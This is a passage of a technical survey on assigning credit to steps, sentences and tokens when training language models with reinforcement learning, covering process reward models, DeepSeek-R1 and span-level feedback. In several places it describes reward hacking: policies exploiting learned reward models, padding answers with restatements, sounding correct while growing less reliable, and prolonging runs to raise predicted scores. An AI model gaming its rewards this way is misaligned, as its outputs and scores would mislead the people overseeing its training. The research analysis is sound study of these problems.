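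Annotators can disagree even about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts until three gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because three never agreed. Uesato and colleagues found that raters agreed 92 per cent of the time on the first wrong step in their training data. When the final answer was right, raters had no wrong answer to show them there was a mistake to find, and their agreement on whether the reasoning contained any error was much closer to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

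How to divide a solution into steps is also a choice. Some solutions in ProcessBench originally split one thought across many short paragraphs, and others put several thoughts in one, so the researchers used a language model to redo the paragraph breaks.

### Estimating step labels by sampling

Human step labels are expensive, so developers looked for an automatic substitute. The common method takes a solution up to step $i$, has a model complete it $K$ times, and counts the completions that reach the right answer:

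$$\hat v_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(\text{completion } k \text{ is right}).$$

Singh and colleagues used continuations in a similar way to reward steps during GRPO. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled $K = 8$ completions per step, or 32 for the four steps of the ferry solution. They tried both soft labels, which are the $\hat v_i$ values themselves, and hard labels, which count a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

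Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, point out that this measures the chance of future success, not whether the step is correct. A model that continues from "200 adults" may correct the error and reach the right answer. If it does so in two of eight completions, the false step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of "correct". On a hard problem, a sound step can be mislabelled too. If a model finishes correctly from that step only 10 per cent of the time, all eight completions fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, and the step gets the label "incorrect".

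To measure the damage, the Qwen team trained process reward models on different labels and gave them two tests. In the first, each model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was the percentage of picks with the right answer. In the second, ProcessBench, each model had to find the first error in a solution or conclude that there was none. The F1 score for this test is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

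| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best of eight (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best results at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at choosing solutions. A simple majority vote scored 66.2 per cent at choosing solutions, better than all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach right answers through faulty steps. A strict grader marks these solutions down and may lose a point for it, because the test of choosing solutions checks only the final answer.

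The sampled labels also change how developers should combine the scores. On a hard problem, a fully correct solution might have success chances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 after its four steps. The product of these scores is 0.08 and the minimum is 0.3, even though the solution will almost certainly reach the right answer. Each estimate already reflects the steps before it, so multiplying them counts the early difficulty several times. For reward models trained on sampled labels, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum, but using it alone means grading the outcome instead of each step.

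To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if sampling and an LLM judge gave the same location for the first error. About 40 per cent of the solutions met this test. The resulting model, which was the same size (7 billion parameters) but trained on more data, reached an F1 score of 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that the researchers asked to critique each step, scored 87.9.

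### The case for outcome rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose training largely avoided the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which GRPO trained to reason using two automatic rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. For each question it wrote 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later up to 65,536. Although GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

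DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model to grade either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks. The company had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training, which researchers call reward hacking, and that retraining the reward models takes more computation and complicates the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts further reasons from DeepSeek's report for abandoning process reward models in particular. Small steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

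The way a policy can exploit step scores depends on how training adds them up. Suppose the reward is the plain sum of the scores. Four sound steps at 0.9 earn 3.6, and ten restatements of the question at 0.99 earn another 9.9, so padding pays. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better formula, in which the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \log q(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t}),$$

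where $q$ is the process reward model's estimate and $z_{1:t}$ are the steps so far. Each restatement now costs 0.01. But raising the score of step 3 from 0.2 to 0.9 gains 1.5, whether the policy has corrected the subtraction or has only made the false one look more plausible. The textbook accordingly warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes direct training on process reward models as vulnerable to exploitation, because the reward models themselves learn from imperfect labels.

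Labels that stop at the first error also work badly for long reasoning, where a model may correct itself later. During training, R1-Zero began to recheck its work, often using the word "wait". If the ferry solution continued with "Wait, 240 − 60 is 180" and ended at £1,020, a grader that counts everything after step 3 as wrong would penalise the correction. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a definition of a major mistake that included steps a solver would have to undo, but it did not cover cases where the solver does undo them.

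DeepSeek's result shows that uniform credit can work very well when a program can check the answer and training is long. It is weaker evidence about whether the reasoning is sound. Zheng and colleagues see the many right answers with faulty steps as a limitation of training on answers alone, though the solutions they studied came from older models. DeepSeek also had to return to learned rewards for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

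For those tasks, the company decided in advance which part of a response each reward would cover. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The safety reward covered both the reasoning and the summary.

### Step grading in 2026

Process reward models remain in use, often to improve an answer after training. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a process reward model scores each step of a finished solution, and the policy keeps the text before the lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest. A bad score wastes some computation here, but no policy learns to exploit it. The step labels come from a model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the method uses confident routing as a sign of sound reasoning. Like the chance of success, this confidence is a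 stand-in for correctness. Researchers have also extended step grading to science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to instructions for biological experiments.

Good step labels are still scarce. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen team's process reward model had the best overall result in its ProcessBench comparison, while a model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, scored very low. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic checker to help build faulty chains of reasoning, so the position of the first error is known without a search. But these planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

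Step-level grading is now most needed in agent runs, where a model may take hundreds of steps, calling tools and reading the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes credit assignment and process supervision as the central technical problem in training them, because a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as runs get longer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that training still relies largely on outcome rewards.

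Recent designs use step rewards cautiously. *HIPIF* (2026) penalises a step only when feedback from the environment clearly shows it was wrong, such as when an action fails, and combines these penalties with the reward for the final result. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) keeps step rewards separate from the reward for the final result, because two runs with the same outcome can differ in whether recorded evidence supports their intermediate work.

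Steps can instead be graded using predictions of success, but these can drift over a run. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a predictor built to compare unfinished runs of coding agents at the same point. Over 500 runs, its average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although it was predicting the same eventual results at both steps. A policy rewarded for each rise in this score would earn reward just by continuing the run.

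### Finding the step that made an agent fail

In failure attribution, researchers look for the step that caused a run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes Who&When, a widely used benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, with one decisive step marked in each run.

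The last visible mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count, which was wrong. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that links such steps by what each used from the others. An LLM judge then considers, for each suspected step, whether a correct alternative was possible at that point and whether it would have turned the failure into a success. In this run, the method identified step 16 as the error, which matched the human annotation.

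Results on the full test are much weaker. Rafi and Kim's *FALAT* (2026) also follows the dependencies between steps and checks whether correcting one would have been enough to prevent the failure. Its best versions found the decisive step in 46.0 per cent of runs from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1 per cent of runs from hand-built ones, outperforming both specialised methods and directly prompted models. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes even frontier models as very poor at locating the failing step on Who&When. A process reward with this accuracy would often penalise the wrong step.

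The labels may be part of the difficulty. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls annotations of the decisive step costly and often ambiguous because they can require considerable expertise. The definitions can also point to different steps. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong year's film rankings at step 5, and another overlooks the date on the table at step 16. Correcting either step would have saved the run. The earliest-error rule selects step 5, but *DeFA* selects the suspect that explains the failure more directly, which could be step 16. A developer training the agents would want to discourage both mistakes, but a test with one marked step per run counts one of the two answers as wrong.

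## Estimating sentence and token credit from whole-response labels

Several methods can estimate which sentences or tokens led to a response's rating when nobody has labeled individual sentences or steps. They use only ratings or comparisons of whole responses and, often, a reward model already trained on them.

### Two explanations for the same preferences

Consider three sentences from the tides answer: the one about the Moon's gravity (G), the false one about the half moon (H) and the advice to walkers (W). Suppose each sentence has a fixed score, a response's score is the sum of its sentences' scores, and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In the data, H and W always appear together. Annotators prefer G alone to all three sentences 73 per cent of the time, and they prefer all three to H and W alone 73 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, 73 per cent corresponds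 to a score difference of 1.

Two quite different sets of scores fit these results:

| | G | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is to blame | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The advice is to blame | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The comparisons show only that the scores of H and W add up to −1. Scores of −3 and 2 would fit just as well, and more comparisons of the same kinds can't narrow them down. Comparing a response made of G and H with one made of G and W would help. If the error is to blame, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, and people choose the first 27 per cent of the time. If the advice is to blame, the scores are reversed, and people choose the first 73 per cent of the time.

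Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that several reward functions can imply the same preferences, so even infinite data may not identify the true one. They add that this ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same policy. Here they don't, because training on the second set of scores would teach a policy to drop the advice but would not teach it to drop the error.

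Inferring sentence scores this way requires that the scores add up to the response's score and that a sentence be worth about the same in every response that contains it. Real text often violates these assumptions: a second copy of a good sentence adds nothing, and the half-moon sentence does less harm if the next one corrects it. A model can allow for this by letting each score depend on the preceding text, but then different sets of scores can fit the same labels equally well. A derivation in *TIS-DPO* (2024) shows that token rewards and token advantages give identical preference probabilities, so comparisons of complete responses cannot distinguish between them. In the earlier example with an ideal value model, the rewards put the whole −1 on the last token of the tides answer, while the advantages put it on "half".

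The sentences should also vary independently across the data, or at least appear without each other often enough for comparisons to separate their effects. Sentences in long answers rarely recur word for word, so a model must match sentences that make the same claim in different words.

### Dividing up a reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates token credit from the attention weights that the reward model uses to combine information from different tokens. The method takes the last layer's weights, computed at the end of the response, and rescales them to add up to 1. A token with weight $\alpha_i$ in a response with score $r$ then receives $\alpha_i r$.

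If the false sentence in the tides answer has 40 per cent of the attention and the other four have 15 per cent each, a score of −1 gives the false sentence −0.40 and each true one −0.15. This is better than an even split, but the true sentences are still penalised. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

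They compared their method with an even split and with the usual reward on the last token. The table gives the average reward during PPO training:

| Task | Attention weights | Even split | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens produced most of the gain, although an even split contains no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, training with a last-token reward became unstable and often failed, while every method that spread the reward stayed stable. Faster or steadier learning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right tokens. An LLM judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention weights to the one trained with last-token rewards in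 69 per cent of cases, but it too was judging finished responses. The paper does not compare the attention weights with human marks.

Spreading a reward helps because later sentences escape earlier penalties, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, and the value model has less to predict.

Dividing a response's score among its sentences or tokens doesn't change which policy is best if the pieces always add up to the original score, because each response's total reward stays the same. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the text grows from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that equals zero for a finished response. With $\gamma = 1$, these additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$ over a whole response to prompt $x$, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

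The guarantee also means that redistribution can't correct the reward model. Suppose the model has learned to penalize the advice, as it might if advice often accompanied errors in its training data. It gives 1 to the response with gravity and the false claim, and 0 to the response with gravity and the advice. The response with the false claim gets the higher total no matter how a method divides the reward, so faster training only makes the policy learn to produce that response sooner.

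Attention weights don't quite have this guarantee in practice. Chan and colleagues' proof assumes that the text so far determines the rest of the response. That is true if the policy always writes its most probable token, but it samples tokens during training. For example, one possible last sentence might bring the response's score to 1.0 and get 10 per cent of the attention, while another brings it to 0.8 and gets 50 per cent. PPO credits them with 0.1 and 0.4, so it pushes the policy towards the sentence that gives the response the lower score.

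Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this by using only the text so far. They run the reward model on the response and read its score after every token, which takes a single pass. Each token's reward is the change in score that it brings:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

These changes add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone, and each can be positive or negative. If the prompt scores 0 and the tides answer scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, −0.9 and −1.0 after each of its five sentences, the first three sentences receive 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the false fourth sentence receives −1.6.

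Training doesn't particularly favor a reward model that assigns credit this way, though this looks like the credit a careful reader would give. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training on complete responses leaves the scores of unfinished ones arbitrary. A model that gave 0 after each of the first four sentences and −1 after the fifth would fit the comparisons equally well, but would attribute the whole penalty to the advice. Real networks are less arbitrary because they use the same parameters for unfinished responses as for short complete ones, but the usual loss doesn't test the intermediate scores.

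Rashid and colleagues propose also training the reward model on partial responses, giving each the label of the full response. With enough data, the model's score for a partial response then reflects how likely it is to lead to a preferred response. This has the same drawback as grading a mathematical step by sampling completions, because a faulty partial response can still be likely to lead to a good final one.

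Li and colleagues nevertheless improved on ordinary PPO in question answering with three base models. In the same experiment, assigning credit by attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO, perhaps because the weights don't reflect what determined the reward model's score. The evidence in both cases is the reward model's scores and GPT-4's ratings, which again apply to whole responses.

Cao and Zhang (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each part adds to different combinations of the others. They report faster training and higher final rewards than with attention weights. Shapley values are a principled way to describe a reward model, but they reproduce its mistakes. If sentence scores simply add up, each sentence's Shapley value is its own score, so if the model wrongly scores the advice −1 and the false claim 0, their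 Shapley values will also be −1 and 0.

### Learning a score for each segment

Another approach is to train a new reward model to score parts of a response. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score segments. They argue that single tokens are too small because many are fragments of words, such as "Brit" or "neo", whose contribution depends on what follows.

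They cut the text where the starting model is unsure what comes next. The entropy of a prediction is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. A new segment begins at token $y_i$ if

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) > c,$$

with a cutoff $c$ of 1.75 in the main experiments. After "The largest tides come at", several continuations are plausible, so "half" might start a segment, while "moon" is easy to predict and would join it. Most segments are a few words long, although some reach about 20 tokens. The boundaries depend on the model's uncertainty, which need not match the units that a reader would judge.

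The reward model gives each segment $a_j$ a score that can depend on the text before it. Yin and colleagues average the scores of a response's $N$ segments,

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, a_{<j}, a_j),$$

and put this average into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They chose an average after looking at examples in which the preferred response seemed better throughout, and they note that other datasets may need a different rule. The choice matters for credit. Under an average, a neutral sentence lowers the score of a good response, whereas under a sum it changes nothing.

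During PPO, however, the policy maximises the sum of the segment rewards, so it could increase its reward just by writing more segments with positive scores. To counter this, Yin and colleagues subtract from each segment's score the typical score at its relative position in the response, then divide by the typical spread there. They estimate both with a regression on the logarithm of the position. Finally, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

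They trained reward models on a large mixture of public preference datasets and used them to train three small policies. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's and the score corrects for length.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini (%) | Phi3.1-mini (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 18.9 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
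| Sentence | 25.6 | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |

Segments did best with all three policies, but they led tokens by only 1.3 points with the largest policy. The position-based adjustment had a bigger effect than the choice of unit. Without it, the segment method fell from 31.1 to 19.6 per cent with Phi3-mini, well below the whole-response method.

Two hybrid runs help explain the gain. When Yin and colleagues used the segment model only to score the finished response, the policy reached 27.2 per cent, almost the same as the whole-response result. The segment model was apparently no better at judging complete responses, so the benefit came from delivering rewards during the response. When they instead used an ordinary reward model to score segments, the policy reached 14.4 per cent, which was worse than with no training. This fits Rashid and colleagues'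 warning about unfinished text.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that the segment scores match anyone's reasons for their judgements. Chan and colleagues gained from an even split, so a useful control would spread the segment model's overall score evenly over the same response. The only direct evidence about credit is two colour-coded examples. In an explanation of earthquakes that repeated itself, the segment model gave the repeated sentences low scores, while a token model still rewarded parts of them. In an explanation of Buddhism, the segment model gave higher scores to the phrases Yin and colleagues considered key. They did not compare its scores with human marks.

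### Sentences as the unit

Sentences were the weakest unit of reward in that comparison, but its sentence splitter also cut the text at commas and colons. Qiu, Li and colleagues got better results in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, using a separate model to find sentence boundaries. They define a sentence's reward as the change in score from its start to its end, as RED does for tokens, but they train the reward model for this use.

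Simply summing these changes would train an ordinary whole-response model, because the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the full response minus that of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues therefore give each sentence a learned weight, which is larger when the text so far resembles the complete response in the model's internal representation. Unequal weights prevent the cancellation, so the intermediate scores affect the loss. But comparisons of whole responses don't determine the weights and the scores separately.

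The model was 2.7 per cent better than a whole-response model on RewardBench, which only tests whether a model can choose the better of two responses. The researchers also trained policies with each reward model in two ways, giving either one score at the end of the response or a reward after every sentence. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the policy it started from, corrected for length.

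| Reward model | Reward given | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Tulu-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | At the end | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| Whole-response | After each sentence | 57.9 | 65.0 |
| Sentence-level | At the end | 60.3 | 63.4 |
| Sentence-level | After each sentence | 60.3 | 71.5 |

Rewarding sentences separately added 8 points for the larger policy but nothing for the smaller one, where all of the sentence model's advantage came from judging complete responses better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that whole-response models score sentences inaccurately, because the smaller policy's raw win rate fell from 71.6 to 54.9 per cent when they used such a model to score sentences. However, the smaller policy's answers also became less than half as long, and the length-corrected results improved for both policies.

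The evidence that the model assigns credit correctly is one answer to a question about education. The model rewarded two sentences of practical advice and penalised a third that contained only a complaint. The example is plausible, but nobody independently marked which sentences were helpful.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that deriving token rewards directly from one score is "ill-posed" and can amplify noise in the reward model. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then among tokens.

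One method keeps an existing reward model and replaces each sentence with several variants. For each replacement, it records the change in the response's score and in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression on these changes gives each sentence a vector $v_i$, which points in the direction in which changes in meaning raise the score. A formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing joint gains, then turns the vectors into positive shares of the total. A small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

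If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the formula makes each share proportional to the length of the vector. Suppose the vector for the false half-moon sentence has length 3 and the vectors for the four true sentences each have length 1. The false sentence then receives 3/7 of the −1, or −0.43, and each true sentence receives −0.14. The replacements could have shown that correcting the false sentence raises the score while changing a true one lowers it, but the formula discards this difference because every share is positive. The result is much like that of attention weights.

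When GPT-4o-mini compared responses, the method beat attention weights in 51.5 per cent of cases and lost in 38.0 per cent. It beat SCAR by a smaller margin, about 48 to 43 per cent. The full method also beat a version that only divided the reward among sentences, by 54.5 to 35.4 per cent. A version that refined only the token rewards came closer to the full method and reached a higher final reward than the sentence-only version. These results support Chen and colleagues' claim that sentence rewards make early training steadier more than they support the idea that sentences are the best unit throughout. The main experiments measure stability and preferences between finished responses, and do not test the sentence shares against human marks.

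### Using the gradient of a step score

Replacing parts of a response one at a time requires many runs of the reward model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents P2T, a method that estimates the effect of every token at once. P2T starts from a process reward model for mathematics, which already scores each step, so it only has to divide those scores among tokens.

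A token's influence is the drop in the step's score when a null token, normally the one used for padding, takes its place. To avoid a separate run for each token, P2T uses the gradient of the score, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the token's embedding:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $E$ is the list of embeddings, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ is that of the null token. One forward and one backward pass give all the influences. The approximation is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two embeddings.

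P2T then divides the absolute value of each token's influence by the sum of these values for its step, which gives the token's share $w_i$. If the step's score is $R_s$, the token receives $R_s + 0.5\,w_i R_s$, which training adds to the usual GRPO advantage. In the ferry problem, suppose step 3 scores −1 and the wrong number, 200, is one token with 60 per cent of the influence. That token receives −1.3, and the others in the step receive between −1 and −1.2. Every token gets the full step score before the extra amount, so the rewards don't add up to the original score and the guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply.

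On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0 per cent after GRPO with outcome rewards, 50.6 with step scores added, and 53.8 with P2T. The division within steps therefore accounted for more of the gain than the step scores themselves. But two further tests make it hard to say that P2T found the tokens at fault:

- A version that kept the signs, so that tokens could be rewarded or penalised within the same step, scored lower, at 52.6. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative amounts may not have balanced.
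- Using the end-of-response token as the null token reduced the score to 50.3, slightly less than with undivided step scores.

An arithmetic error also may not belong to a single token. The mistake in "240 − 60 = 200" lies in the relation between the three numbers, and changing any of them could affect the step's score. The evidence for P2T is benchmark accuracy and training speed, and it doesn't include a comparison of P2T's influences with tokens that people had marked as wrong.

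### Comparing the estimates with human marks

The evidence for DPO variants that learn token credit has similar gaps. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the token rewards implied by ordinary DPO for one pair of responses were nearly uniform, although a few wrong tokens, such as "13", scored lower. An alternative, DPO-BMC, gave more credit to important words such as "descending order". *Se-DPO* (August 2026) reports that, in representative samples, variable names received more credit than comment markers in code, and character names received more credit in stories. These patterns are reasonable, but an important word is not necessarily what made an annotator prefer a response.

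Better evidence comes from mathematics, where the predictions of Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model mostly matched human step labels. But a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer, whereas an annotator choosing between two explanations of the tides may tolerate a false sentence or miss it.

Researchers could run a comparable test on ordinary answers with QA-Feedback, since the same workers provided both preferences and error marks. They could train a segment or sentence model on the preferences alone and measure how often its lowest scores fall on marked errors, with an even split and a random choice as baselines. They could also delete the model's lowest-scoring sentence, ask people to compare the shortened answer with the original, and repeat this with a randomly chosen sentence. This would provide the kind of comparison that separates H from W and test the model's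 explanation on responses that may not be in its training data.

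## Training on marked passages and local rewrites

If someone corrects one sentence of an answer and leaves the rest alone, a preference for the corrected version is almost certainly about that sentence. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this idea. Annotators mark passages they like or dislike in a long response and give their reasons. The model that wrote the response then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and the researchers pair each version with the one before it.

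### From marked passages to preference pairs

Suppose an annotator marks the half-moon sentence in the tides answer because it is false, and the advice to walkers because it sounds like a lecture. The model writes two new versions. The first three sentences are the same in every version, so the table shows only the last two sentences.

| Version | Fourth sentence | Fifth sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $a^0$ | The largest tides come at half moon, when the Sun and the Moon pull at right angles. | Tide tables list the times for most harbours, and walkers should always check them before crossing sands. |
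| $a^1$ | The largest tides come at new moon and full moon, when the Sun and the Moon pull along the same line. | As in $a^0$ |
| $a^2$ | As in $a^1$ | Tide tables list the times for most harbours. |

This chain gives two preference pairs, $a^1$ over $a^0$ and $a^2$ over $a^1$. As with Crome's rewritten answers, text that both versions share, such as the advice to walkers in the first pair, can't explain the preference. A single pair of $a^2$ over $a^0$ wouldn't show whether the correction or the cut led to the preference.

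The pairs also provide no information about faults that the annotator left unmarked. If the third sentence is confusing, it is equally confusing in both versions. A method that treated all unmarked text as good would reward the confusing sentence.

A pair like this shows where the fault is more clearly than it shows which property of the text was at fault, because rewriting a passage to fix one fault usually changes its length and wording too. In one example from CH-Wang and colleagues, a response discusses a disappointed review of the restaurant Nacho Daddy. The rewrite replaced a sentence about the reviewer wanting generous toppings with two longer sentences about how toppings should cover each chip. A policy trained on such pairs could learn to write longer responses.

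The rewriting model may also edit beyond the marked passage if the surrounding text needs it. The researchers measured the edit distance between versions and regenerated chains in which a step had changed several places. But the preference label comes from the order of the versions, and no annotator confirmed that each rewrite was an improvement. If the model had changed the timing of the largest tides from half moon to crescent moon, the new version would still have been labeled as preferred. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, for example because its style has become inconsistent.

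### What the annotators marked

GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice using the source document. In a pilot study, three annotators explained their marks in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It repeats itself unnecessarily". Four new annotators then marked passages, ticked reasons and chose the better response in each pair. They could also add comments.

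The resulting dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span. The spans total about 115,000 words and average 79, nearly the length of the whole tides answer. A typical mark therefore narrows the referent to a paragraph, and the rewriting model has to infer from the reasons what to change within it.

Marking took little extra time. Annotators needed 455 seconds per pair of responses with the full procedure, compared with 419 seconds for a simple comparison. Finer feedback on images had added far more time. Reading time probably explains the difference between text and images, because anyone comparing two long responses to a hard question has already done most of the work needed to mark them.

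The full procedure produces 10.4 preference pairs on average, including one from the comparison, which makes it more than nine times as fast per pair as the comparison alone. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and the extra pairs added little in their results.

### Agreement on spans

All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this low agreement doesn't mean the annotators actively disagreed. They didn't have to mark every fault, and an annotator who skipped a passage might still accept another's complaint about it.

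Other annotation projects partly support this view. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false claims in news stories, reports much higher agreement when overlapping marks count as a match than when both annotators must select exactly the same words. But in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators' error marks overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap. CH-Wang and colleagues give no figure for overlap. Their annotators may have drawn different boundaries around the same passages or marked different passages.

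One way to test whether annotators agree would be to ask them to accept or reject one another's marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tried something similar with translations, and agreement rose when raters revised existing marks. But the researchers had planted some fake errors, and raters kept more of them than the researchers expected, so this test could overstate agreement.

### Ratings of the trained models

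CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama to imitate the final rewrites. They then trained copies of that model on different kinds of preference pair:

- First edits pair the original response with the version that fixes only its first disliked passage.
- Full rewrites pair the original with the final version.
- Stepwise edits pair each version with the next.

The researchers trained another copy of Llama on ordinary comparisons, without the preliminary fine-tuning. They compared the models' answers and computed Elo ratings, under which a model rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the best model in human judgments.

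| Training | Preference pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval | LLM judge Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final rewrites only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
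| Stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The model trained on stepwise edits should beat the one trained on comparisons about 73 per cent of the time. The human evidence is thin, because four people made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or 12 to 13 for each pairing of models, and the interval only just excludes zero. The LLM judge's 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts showed a clearer advantage.

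Stepwise edits did not significantly beat full rewrites with either kind of judge. Their 22-point lead corresponds to winning 53 per cent of comparisons. When both methods use the same number of pairs, the lead shrinks to 8 points in human judgments, and the LLM judge rates full rewrites slightly higher.

This is probably because the annotator's marks had already removed most of the ambiguity. In a full rewrite, nearly every difference from the original addresses one of the annotator's complaints, whereas two independent responses differ in many ways unrelated to the annotator's choice. Splitting the rewrite into steps adds only information about how much each correction matters.

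The result for first edits also suggests that a local difference isn't enough. These pairs differ in one place too, but the LLM judge rated the model trained on them far below the one trained on stepwise edits. Because the chain of edits runs from left to right, first edits fall mostly near the start of responses, so this model had little chance to learn from later faults.

### How fair was the comparison?

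The model trained on ordinary comparisons was at a disadvantage because it lacked the preliminary fine-tuning and used a different loss, although the researchers chose each method's loss on validation data. The fine-tuning alone didn't improve Llama's rating, so it can't directly account for the 169-point gap. But it could still have made the later training on rewrites more effective. Training a fine-tuned copy on ordinary comparisons would have shown whether the fine-tuning mattered.

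An even more useful control would have the same model rewrite its responses with no feedback, or with marks on randomly chosen passages. Without such a control, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the annotators' marks and how much from rewriting.

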